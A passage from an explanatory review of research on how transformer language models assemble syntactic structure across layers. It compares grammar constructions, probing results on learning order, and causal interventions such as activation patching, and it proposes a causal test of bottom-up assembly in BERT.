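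The small grammar above shows why this can work. At the gap in *ab?*, a model could store two conditional answers from the beginning: if the last two symbols form a Y, it expects *a* with a probability of 3/4, and if the last symbol stands alone after an X, it expects *c*. Once the model identifies the first two symbols as an X, the second answer applies. The model then makes the same prediction as the outside pass without a separate top-down pass.

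In the construction by Zhou and colleagues, the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the string's length. The number of levels in a balanced binary tree grows at the same rate, but in a lopsided tree it can grow almost as fast as the length.

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, study autoregressive models and grammars with a fixed number of levels *d*. Their construction also has an upward pass followed by a downward one. First, *d* ordinary transformer layers combine symbols into phrases, one level at a time. Then 5*d* + 7 feedforward layers work out which phrases could come next, starting near the root and ending with the terminals. The downward pass needs no attention because all the necessary information has already reached the last position.

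For balanced trees with two branches at every node, the requirements are:

| Construction | 16 symbols, 4 levels | 256 symbols, 8 levels | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 31 layers | 511 layers | up, then down |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 4 layers | 8 layers | both at once |
| Zhou and colleagues | a multiple of 4 | the same multiple of 8 | local to global |
| Nandakumar and colleagues | 4 layers + 27 feedforward layers | 8 layers + 47 feedforward layers | up, then down |

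The constructions cover different ranges of grammars. Zhao and colleagues' construction works for any probabilistic context-free grammar if the sentences are not too long, whereas Garnier-Brun and colleagues' assumes a single tree shape. Nandakumar and colleagues allow several shapes but use a separate attention head for each, so they acknowledge that their result is a poor guide to how large a model would need to be for real English. Ordinary transformers also have no long stack of feedforward layers at the end.

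The downward pass can therefore happen after the upward pass or at the same time, and only measurements can show which happens in a trained model. A 12-layer model has too few layers to parse an English sentence with the slowest method, but enough for the faster ones if the tree isn't too deep.

### Fixed and varied tree shapes

Real sentences don't come with the shape of their trees marked, so a model has to find the shape and the labels together. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies the effect of not being given the shape, using its own type of grammar.

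The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Every symbol can expand into two or three symbols of the next level, so strings have between 8 and 27 symbols, and their trees can have 1,872 different shapes. A quarter of all possible pairs and triples are valid phrases, so false phrases are common. For example, if a string ends in *abc*, the three symbols may form one phrase, or *bc* may be a phrase and *a* the end of the previous one.

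Parley trained GPT-2-style models to predict only the last symbol of each string. One group trained on all the shapes, with two-way and three-way splits equally likely. The other trained only on the shape in which every split is three-way. Parley then tested both groups on new 27-symbol strings with that shape. Only about one in 8,000 strings in the varied data has it, so a model trained on that data can't pass by memorising the shape.

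Parley then trained two kinds of linear probe on every layer. One identified hidden nodes (the phrases of the true tree) from the vector of each phrase's last symbol. The other predicted the string's missing last symbol from the final position, which shows how well the network would predict that symbol if it stopped at that layer.

With the fixed shape, a 3-layer model learned in stages, each using one more level of the grammar, and the best prediction for stage *k* could be read out after layer *k*. The prediction improved from the first layer to the last, with no separate parsing phase. This fits the construction by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, in which a network needs only as many layers as the tree has levels.

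The models worked differently when the shapes varied. Parley trained one model with 6 layers and another with 12. In both, the probe for the highest node tested, which covers the first nine symbols, reached its full accuracy by about the middle of the network, while the prediction of the last symbol kept improving in the second half. This prediction also took more layers to reach its final quality in fully trained models than in models that had learned only two levels of the grammar. Parley found roughly the same pattern for strings of other lengths and shapes.

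This time, no 3-layer model reached the best possible prediction, although Parley tried wider vectors, a range of training settings and about ten million training steps. Parley suspects that four layers are the minimum, one more than the number of levels, but training may have missed 3-layer weights that would work. Six layers trained better and more reliably, and twelve brought no further improvement.

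Both models switch from building nodes to improving the prediction near their middle layers, so the 12-layer model seems to have spread the same work over twice as many layers. In *Derivational Probing*, by contrast, BERT's expected layers rose only slightly when the number of layers doubled.

### Is the second half a downward pass?

Parley interprets the two halves as an inside pass followed by an outside pass. The evidence for the upward half is fairly direct, because the probes identify nodes of the true tree. However, a node that a probe can decode does not necessarily affect the model's prediction. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that several decodable signals have different causal roles in models trained on strings of brackets.

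The downward half is inferred from the improving prediction of the last symbol. The probes for hidden nodes don't show anything moving down the tree, because they cover phrases that are complete before the final one begins, and the outside pass would have to work on the unfinished phrases around the missing symbol. In a 27-symbol string, it would first determine the node over the last nine symbols, then the node over the last three, and finally the symbol. Probes for these two nodes at the final position could test this. If the nine-symbol node became readable at a lower layer than the three-symbol node, the model would be working downward.

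A simpler process could also explain the late improvement. Information about the first nine symbols is initially stored at position 9, and the network must move it to the end of the string and combine it with information from elsewhere. The prediction would improve as it did so, even if the model never worked through the unfinished phrases from top to bottom.

False phrases could also show whether a model runs the inside and outside passes one after the other. In the small grammar, the inside pass gives Y a positive probability in *abc*, and only the outside pass removes it. A model that parses upward and then downward should therefore contain traces of the false Y in its middle layers and lose them later. If the false Y could never be decoded, or disappeared while the larger phrases were still forming, the model would be combining the two passes. Parley's illustration of the algorithm includes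 such a correction, but the probes tested only for true nodes.

The number of layers could also account for some of the difference between the results for fixed and varied shapes. Parley shows the layer-by-layer predictions of a 3-layer model for the fixed shape, but of 6- and 12-layer models for varied shapes. Results from a 6-layer model trained on the fixed shape would settle this.

Of the three hypotheses about English, the upward phase supports bottom-up assembly, at least in small models trained on a grammar with clear levels. A later downward phase would not make the process top-down, though it could delay some micro edges in ambiguous sentences.

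### Order of learning

In Parley's experiments, models also learned small structures before large ones. To see what they had learned at each stage, Parley saved the varied-shape model four times during training:

| Stage | Training step | What the prediction uses | Newly readable node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | the last two or three symbols, without knowing whether they form a pair or a triple | none of those tested |
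| 1b | 16,384 | the last three symbols, correctly treated as a triple | symbols 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | the last nine symbols | symbols 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | the whole string | symbols 1–9 |

The step from 1a to 1b shows how context resolves an ambiguity. If symbols 22 to 24 form a valid triple, the symbols after them probably form a triple too, and the model can stop considering the possibility that the string ends in a pair. Parley estimates that not knowing this raises the loss by (1 − *f*) ln 2, where *f* is the share of valid pairs and triples, or about half a nat when *f* is one quarter. Models trained on the fixed shape avoid this extra loss because every phrase they see is a triple.

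Garnier-Brun and colleagues found similar stages in masked models. Early in training, the models' predictions resembled those of an algorithm that used only the lowest level of the tree, and they later matched algorithms that used more and more levels. One reason is that nearby symbols are more strongly related than distant ones, so a model needs less data to learn how nearby symbols are related. Once it has grouped neighbours into phrases, it can learn relations between the phrases.

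Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, seem to contradict this. They divided grammars into subgrammars, each consisting of everything a given nonterminal can produce. In English, the rules for noun phrases would form a subgrammar. Performance on all the subgrammars improved in parallel in small autoregressive transformers. They contrast this with children, who master simple structures first.

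They also proved that a model's avoidable loss is a sum over subgrammars. If the model treats a subgrammar in the same way wherever it occurs, the formula is

$$D(G)=\sum_i p_i\,D(A_i)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, $A_i$ is a subgrammar directly below the root, and $p_i$ is the probability that it occurs. The formula doesn't by itself imply parallel learning, because a sum can also shrink one term at a time. Schulz and colleagues derive parallel learning only under further strong assumptions, and otherwise rely on their experiments.

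They suggest two reasons why earlier work found stages: the models predicted only the last symbol of each string, and the grammars had no recursion (phrases that contain phrases of the same type). Parley's experiments share both features. Predicting only the last symbol can't be the whole explanation, because Garnier-Brun and colleagues masked symbols at random positions and still found stages. Their trees had a fixed depth, though, so the lack of recursion may matter more.

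The studies also divide the grammar differently. In one of Schulz and colleagues' main examples, the root expands into three subgrammars side by side, like a subject, a verb and an object. Parley's stages are nested, with each level built from the one below. A model could learn subjects and objects at the same time and still learn short phrases before long ones within each. To compare the results properly, researchers would have to measure both kinds of division in the same models.

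In Parley's models, the order of learning happens to match the order across layers. In the early stages, only the first few layers improved the prediction, and the models used more layers as they learned deeper structure. *Unraveling Syntax* tracks losses during training, not the layers where phrases become readable, so its finding of parallel learning isn't evidence that the layers assemble structure in parallel.

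## Whether the model uses the structure it builds

Even if a probe can read the edge caused–stir from layer 4 of BERT, the layers above may not use it. Researchers fit the probe with annotated trees, so it may pick out information that the network doesn't use.

To test for use, researchers intervene. They change something inside the network while it processes a sentence, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes. The usual methods are:

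- Ablation deletes part of a vector, such as the directions that a probe relies on.
- Activation patching copies a vector from one run into another. A researcher might process a sentence about *the senators*, but replace that noun's vector at layer 3 with the vector from a sentence about *the senator*. If the model then prefers a singular verb, it was using the number information in that vector.
- Attention knockout stops one word from receiving information from another at a chosen layer.

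Almost any damage can disrupt a network, so a convincing study also does the same amount of damage at random and compares the effects. Interventions are still fairly rare. Graichen and colleagues found them in only 19 percent of the studies they reviewed.

### Agreement errors and the timing of the clause frame

*Derivational Probing* relates the order in which BERT builds syntactic structure to its behaviour, without intervening on the model. Someya and colleagues tested whether BERT scores "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" higher than the same sentence with *avoids*. They used 1,000 sentences of this form, each with a noun between the subject and the verb. BERT doesn't directly give the probability of a whole sentence, so they computed each score by masking each word in turn and combining the probabilities of the missing words.

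BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 cases and BERT-large in 983. Errors tended to occur when the macro structure formed early in BERT-base and when it formed late in BERT-large. In the pair illustrated for BERT-large, the subject lined up with the verb around layer 5 in the successful sentence and around layer 12 in the failed one. Someya and colleagues suggest that the macro structure has an optimal range of layers in which to form, and that building it too early or too late harms agreement.

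The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on 16 errors in BERT-base and 17 in the other model. Each sentence has two macro edges, so BERT-base's errors contain only 32, and a single edge changes the macro score by about three points. The error bars don't show how much the results would vary with a different set of 16 errors.

The two models also show opposite trends. A shared optimum near layer 5 could explain this if BERT-base sometimes builds structure too early and BERT-large sometimes builds it too late. But errors should then rise on both sides of the optimum within each model, and in each they rise on only one.

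A misplaced link between subject and verb also can't easily explain the illustrated failures, which are "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" for BERT-base and the same sentence with *senators* for BERT-large. Both nouns are plural, so a model that mistook *architects* for the subject should still have chosen *avoid*. In both successful examples the second noun is singular, so the difference in timing may come from the nouns rather than from whether the model succeeded.

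The trees also seem to come from complete sentences, while the probabilities come from runs with a masked word. When BERT assigns probabilities to *avoid* and *avoids*, the verb is masked, so the clause frame may develop at different layers than in the complete sentence.

A better test would use all 1,000 sentences and measure how strongly BERT prefers each grammatical version. If there is an optimal layer, the preference should weaken on both sides of it within the same model. Even this pattern would only be a correlation, because an unusual sentence could both delay the clause frame and make agreement harder.

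### Better trees without better grammar

If models rely on the trees that probes find, one might expect models with better trees to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues compared tree quality with grammar scores in their 32 models, using BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each.

The structural probe's UUAS explained about 5 percent of the variation in overall BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = .12). A probe that predicts each word's head had no measurable relationship with accuracy. Among individual grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like *themselves* with their antecedents was significantly related to tree quality. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe with no syntactic task predicted scores on irregular word forms.

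They also looked at single edges. For agreement, the critical edge joins the subject to the verb, which in a one-clause sentence is a macro edge. In most models, on three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success on the critical edge matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40 to 60 percent of the time. This is little better than chance, since a probe and a model that were each right half the time, independently of each other, would match in 50 percent of cases.

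Comparing whole sentences gave a similar result. There were only 8 sets out of 67 where at least five models built clearly better trees for the sentences they judged correctly than for those they got wrong.

None of this proves that the models don't use their trees. Two models could both depend on syntactic structure and still differ in accuracy for other reasons, such as vocabulary. Agarwal and colleagues took each model's trees from the layer that scored best on newspaper text, but the output may depend on a different layer. They also did not intervene on the models.

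A later study, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026), suggests that the choice of layer matters. It tested sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. The first type is harder for a model that picks the nearest noun. The study used 24 items of each type, in English, Chinese and German.

On questions of the *promised* type, the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3 model chose the right paraphrase only 25 percent of the time, although a probe could read the right answer from its vectors 90 percent of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version chose correctly 58 percent of the time, while the probe reached 100 percent. These gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the probe's score is the best from many layers and combinations of vectors.

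Lu and colleagues also report preliminary patching results. In instruction-tuned models, the layer that mattered for the output was about ten layers above the one where the probe did best. A probe could therefore read micro edges at an earlier layer than macro edges even if the model uses both at the same later layer.

### Brackets: what a model encodes and what it needs

A small artificial task most clearly separates the structure that can be read from a model from the structure the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 or more bracket types. After "( [ { }", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "]". To choose it, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

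Probes could read a bracket's nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the tree from the models' vectors, though not very accurately. The researchers then deleted the directions that the distance probe used. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on brackets at least ten positions apart.

| Directions deleted, out of 64 | Probe's directions | Random directions |
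|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Deleting the probe's directions did less harm than deleting random ones. By contrast, blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by only 1.4.

The models may still use tree distance. The first test could have missed this, because the researchers trained its probes on the output of the last layer, after attention had already found the right bracket. When they instead removed the probe's directions from the calculation of the attention weights, the weight on the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. They conclude that attention probably uses this information. But they report no random control for this second test, so some of the drop may come from the damage that removing any directions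 would do.

They also trained four small models on template sentences with a subject, up to three prepositional phrases and a verb. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced agreement to chance in three models. The fourth also passed some of the information through its first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked both routes. The subject–verb link is a macro relation, and these models clearly depend on it. But the template removes every other clue to the verb's number, and real English often includes such clues.

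Other tasks give different results. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* found that removing the single direction that encodes stack depth reduced accuracy to almost zero in models trained on languages that require counting. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find paths through small trees described in the prompt. Deleting six directions that encoded distance and depth hurt performance about as much as deleting the six most prominent directions in the model's reasoning. On school maths problems, the same kind of deletion lowered a 14-billion-parameter chat model's score by 34 points, compared with 6 for random directions.

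The difference may arise because these tasks need different information. Finding a path through a tree depends on distances, whereas closing a bracket requires only the matching opening bracket. Predicting an English word may sometimes require the structure of the whole clause and sometimes just the previous word, so a single test can't show whether a language model "uses syntax".

### Interventions at each layer

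Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed the syntax tree that a probe decodes from BERT-large's word vectors. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where *was* fits if only the dog is falling and *were* fits if the boy is falling too. At one layer at a time, they adjusted the vectors in small steps until the probe's output matched the tree for one of the two meanings. They then ran the remaining layers and checked which verb BERT gave the higher probability.

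Edits at roughly layers 5 to 20 of 24 moved the predictions in the expected direction. This is some of the best evidence that BERT uses the kind of structure a probe recovers, and it suggests that BERT does so within those layers. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, the probes recovered trees just as well, but changing the trees did not have this effect on the answers. The effects also varied between probes, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

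Researchers studying autoregressive models have mostly traced subject-verb agreement. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched activations in Gemma 2B on sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. In the early layers, the subject noun's vector determined whether the predicted verb was singular or plural. At layer 13 of 18, this information moved to the last word before the verb, mainly through one attention head. The head wrote it along a single direction, with plural at one end and singular at the other, and neurons in the following feedforward network then promoted the matching verb forms.

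Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction in English sentences. Adding it to the head's output in Spanish sentences switched the predicted verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. Two other Gemma models had a similar head. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same movement in OLMo-2-13B, where patching matters at the subject in early layers and at the last word in late layers.

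These results expose a limit of the structural probe in autoregressive models. In "The concert caused a major stir", the probe infers the edge between *caused* and *concert* from the vectors of both words. But when GPT-2 chooses the word *caused*, that word has no vector yet. The edge can help only with later words, so agreement must depend on what the model has already gathered at *concert*. An edge that becomes readable at layer 5 of *caused* therefore doesn't show when the model used the subject to choose its verb.

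*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended attention-head patching to 29 languages and five model families. The models relied on similar heads across languages that mark person and number on the verb. The study's prompts use bare pronouns as subjects, so they contain no subject phrase to compare with the clause frame.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, come closer to such a comparison. In seven models, they identified the 1 percent of units (single numbers in the layers' outputs) that reacted most to each of BLiMP's 67 kinds of grammatical error. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma.

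Agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in *these senators*, is a micro relation, while agreement between subject and verb is a macro relation. The different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent of their top units with one another, but only 6 to 8 percent with other phenomena. Each unit belongs to one layer, so when two relations share a unit, both matter at that layer. This is only weak evidence against fully separate stages for phrases and clauses, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the units at the last token of each sentence, where they may simply respond to any agreement error. Counting how many units each layer contributes to the two kinds of agreement would give a rough order in which the model uses them.

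Chen and Chin tested whether a change at a low layer alters the structure at higher layers. They used questions in which the main verb determines what kind of clause follows, such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" They replaced one main verb's vector with the other's, without changing the sentence's words. Then they used their probes to measure distances at the higher layers.

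Swapping in *think* should move *what* and the pronoun apart and bring the pronoun and its verb together, while swapping in *expect* should do the opposite. All four changes appeared in 8 of 13 models, and in 11 models at least one of the two swaps had both expected effects. Exchanging verbs of the same type, such as *think* and *believe*, had no consistent effect. The changes were largest when the swap was at layer 1.

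*He–ate* is a micro edge under the definition used here, because *think* is the main verb. So information from the top of the tree influenced a relation lower down, which we would not expect if the process were strictly bottom-up. But the swapped vector came from a low layer and carried mostly information about the verb itself, including which kinds of clause it allows, so the result doesn't show that the model had already built the clause frame. Chen and Chin also measured only distances between vectors, and they leave open whether the model's predictions depend on those distances.

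### A causal test of the order

Combining these methods would make it possible to test the order of assembly directly. The main question is whether the clause frame still forms if the phrases below it are damaged. In BERT, for instance, the test could go as follows:

1. Train a separate structural probe on each layer. A scalar mix would be unsuitable, because it would include layers from before the damage.
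2. At layer 3, adjust the vectors of "The concert caused a major stir" until the probe attaches *The* to *caused* instead of *concert*. The target distances for both macro edges stay at 1.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how quickly the distances for caused–concert and caused–stir approach 1.
4. Repeat the test the other way round. Attach *stir* to *concert* instead of *caused*, keep the edges inside the phrases intact, and see whether those edges continue to improve.

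The possible results are easier to interpret together:

| How the model works | Clause frame after damage to phrases | Phrases after damage to the clause frame |
|---|---|---|
| It builds the frame from finished phrases | late or missing | normal |
| It fits phrases into a finished frame | normal | late or missing |
| It builds both independently | normal | normal |
| Each helps to build the other | late or missing | late or missing |

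The third row matters most for interpreting *Derivational Probing*, because BERT's expected layers can't rule it out.

The damage has to be specific to the phrase, because changing the vector of *concert* could weaken its link to the verb even if the phrase *The concert* played no part in building that link. One control is to make an equally large change that leaves the tree intact. Another is to compare the verb's links to its subject and object. If BERT builds the frame from finished phrases, damage inside the subject should delay the caused–concert link much more than the caused–stir link.

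Researchers should use a second, separately trained probe to check that the edit changed the tree and did not just exploit a weakness of the first probe. They should compare distances as well as UUAS, because a wrong micro edge can push a correct macro edge out of the spanning tree.

BERT may also repair the phrase, since the original words are still largely recoverable from its vectors. Even then, if the phrase recovered two layers late and the clause frame also appeared two layers late, that would be strong evidence that the clause frame depends on the phrase.

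The reverse test is harder in BERT because most phrases are readable before the clause frame. The phrases may be nearly complete by the time the frame can be damaged, so the damage would have little effect on them. Longer sentences with phrases that BERT resolves late would help.

Attention knockout is a check that doesn't rely on editing vectors through a probe. Researchers could block attention between *The* and *concert* in the first three layers and see when the link between *caused* and *concert* appears. Information might still travel through a third word, so they would need to confirm that the phrase *The concert* had become unreadable.

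Finally, the experiment should include a prediction that depends on the clause frame, such as whether a masked verb is singular or plural. After damage to a phrase, BERT might build the frame late and still predict the right verb form. In that case, the order of assembly would be real, but this prediction would not depend on it.
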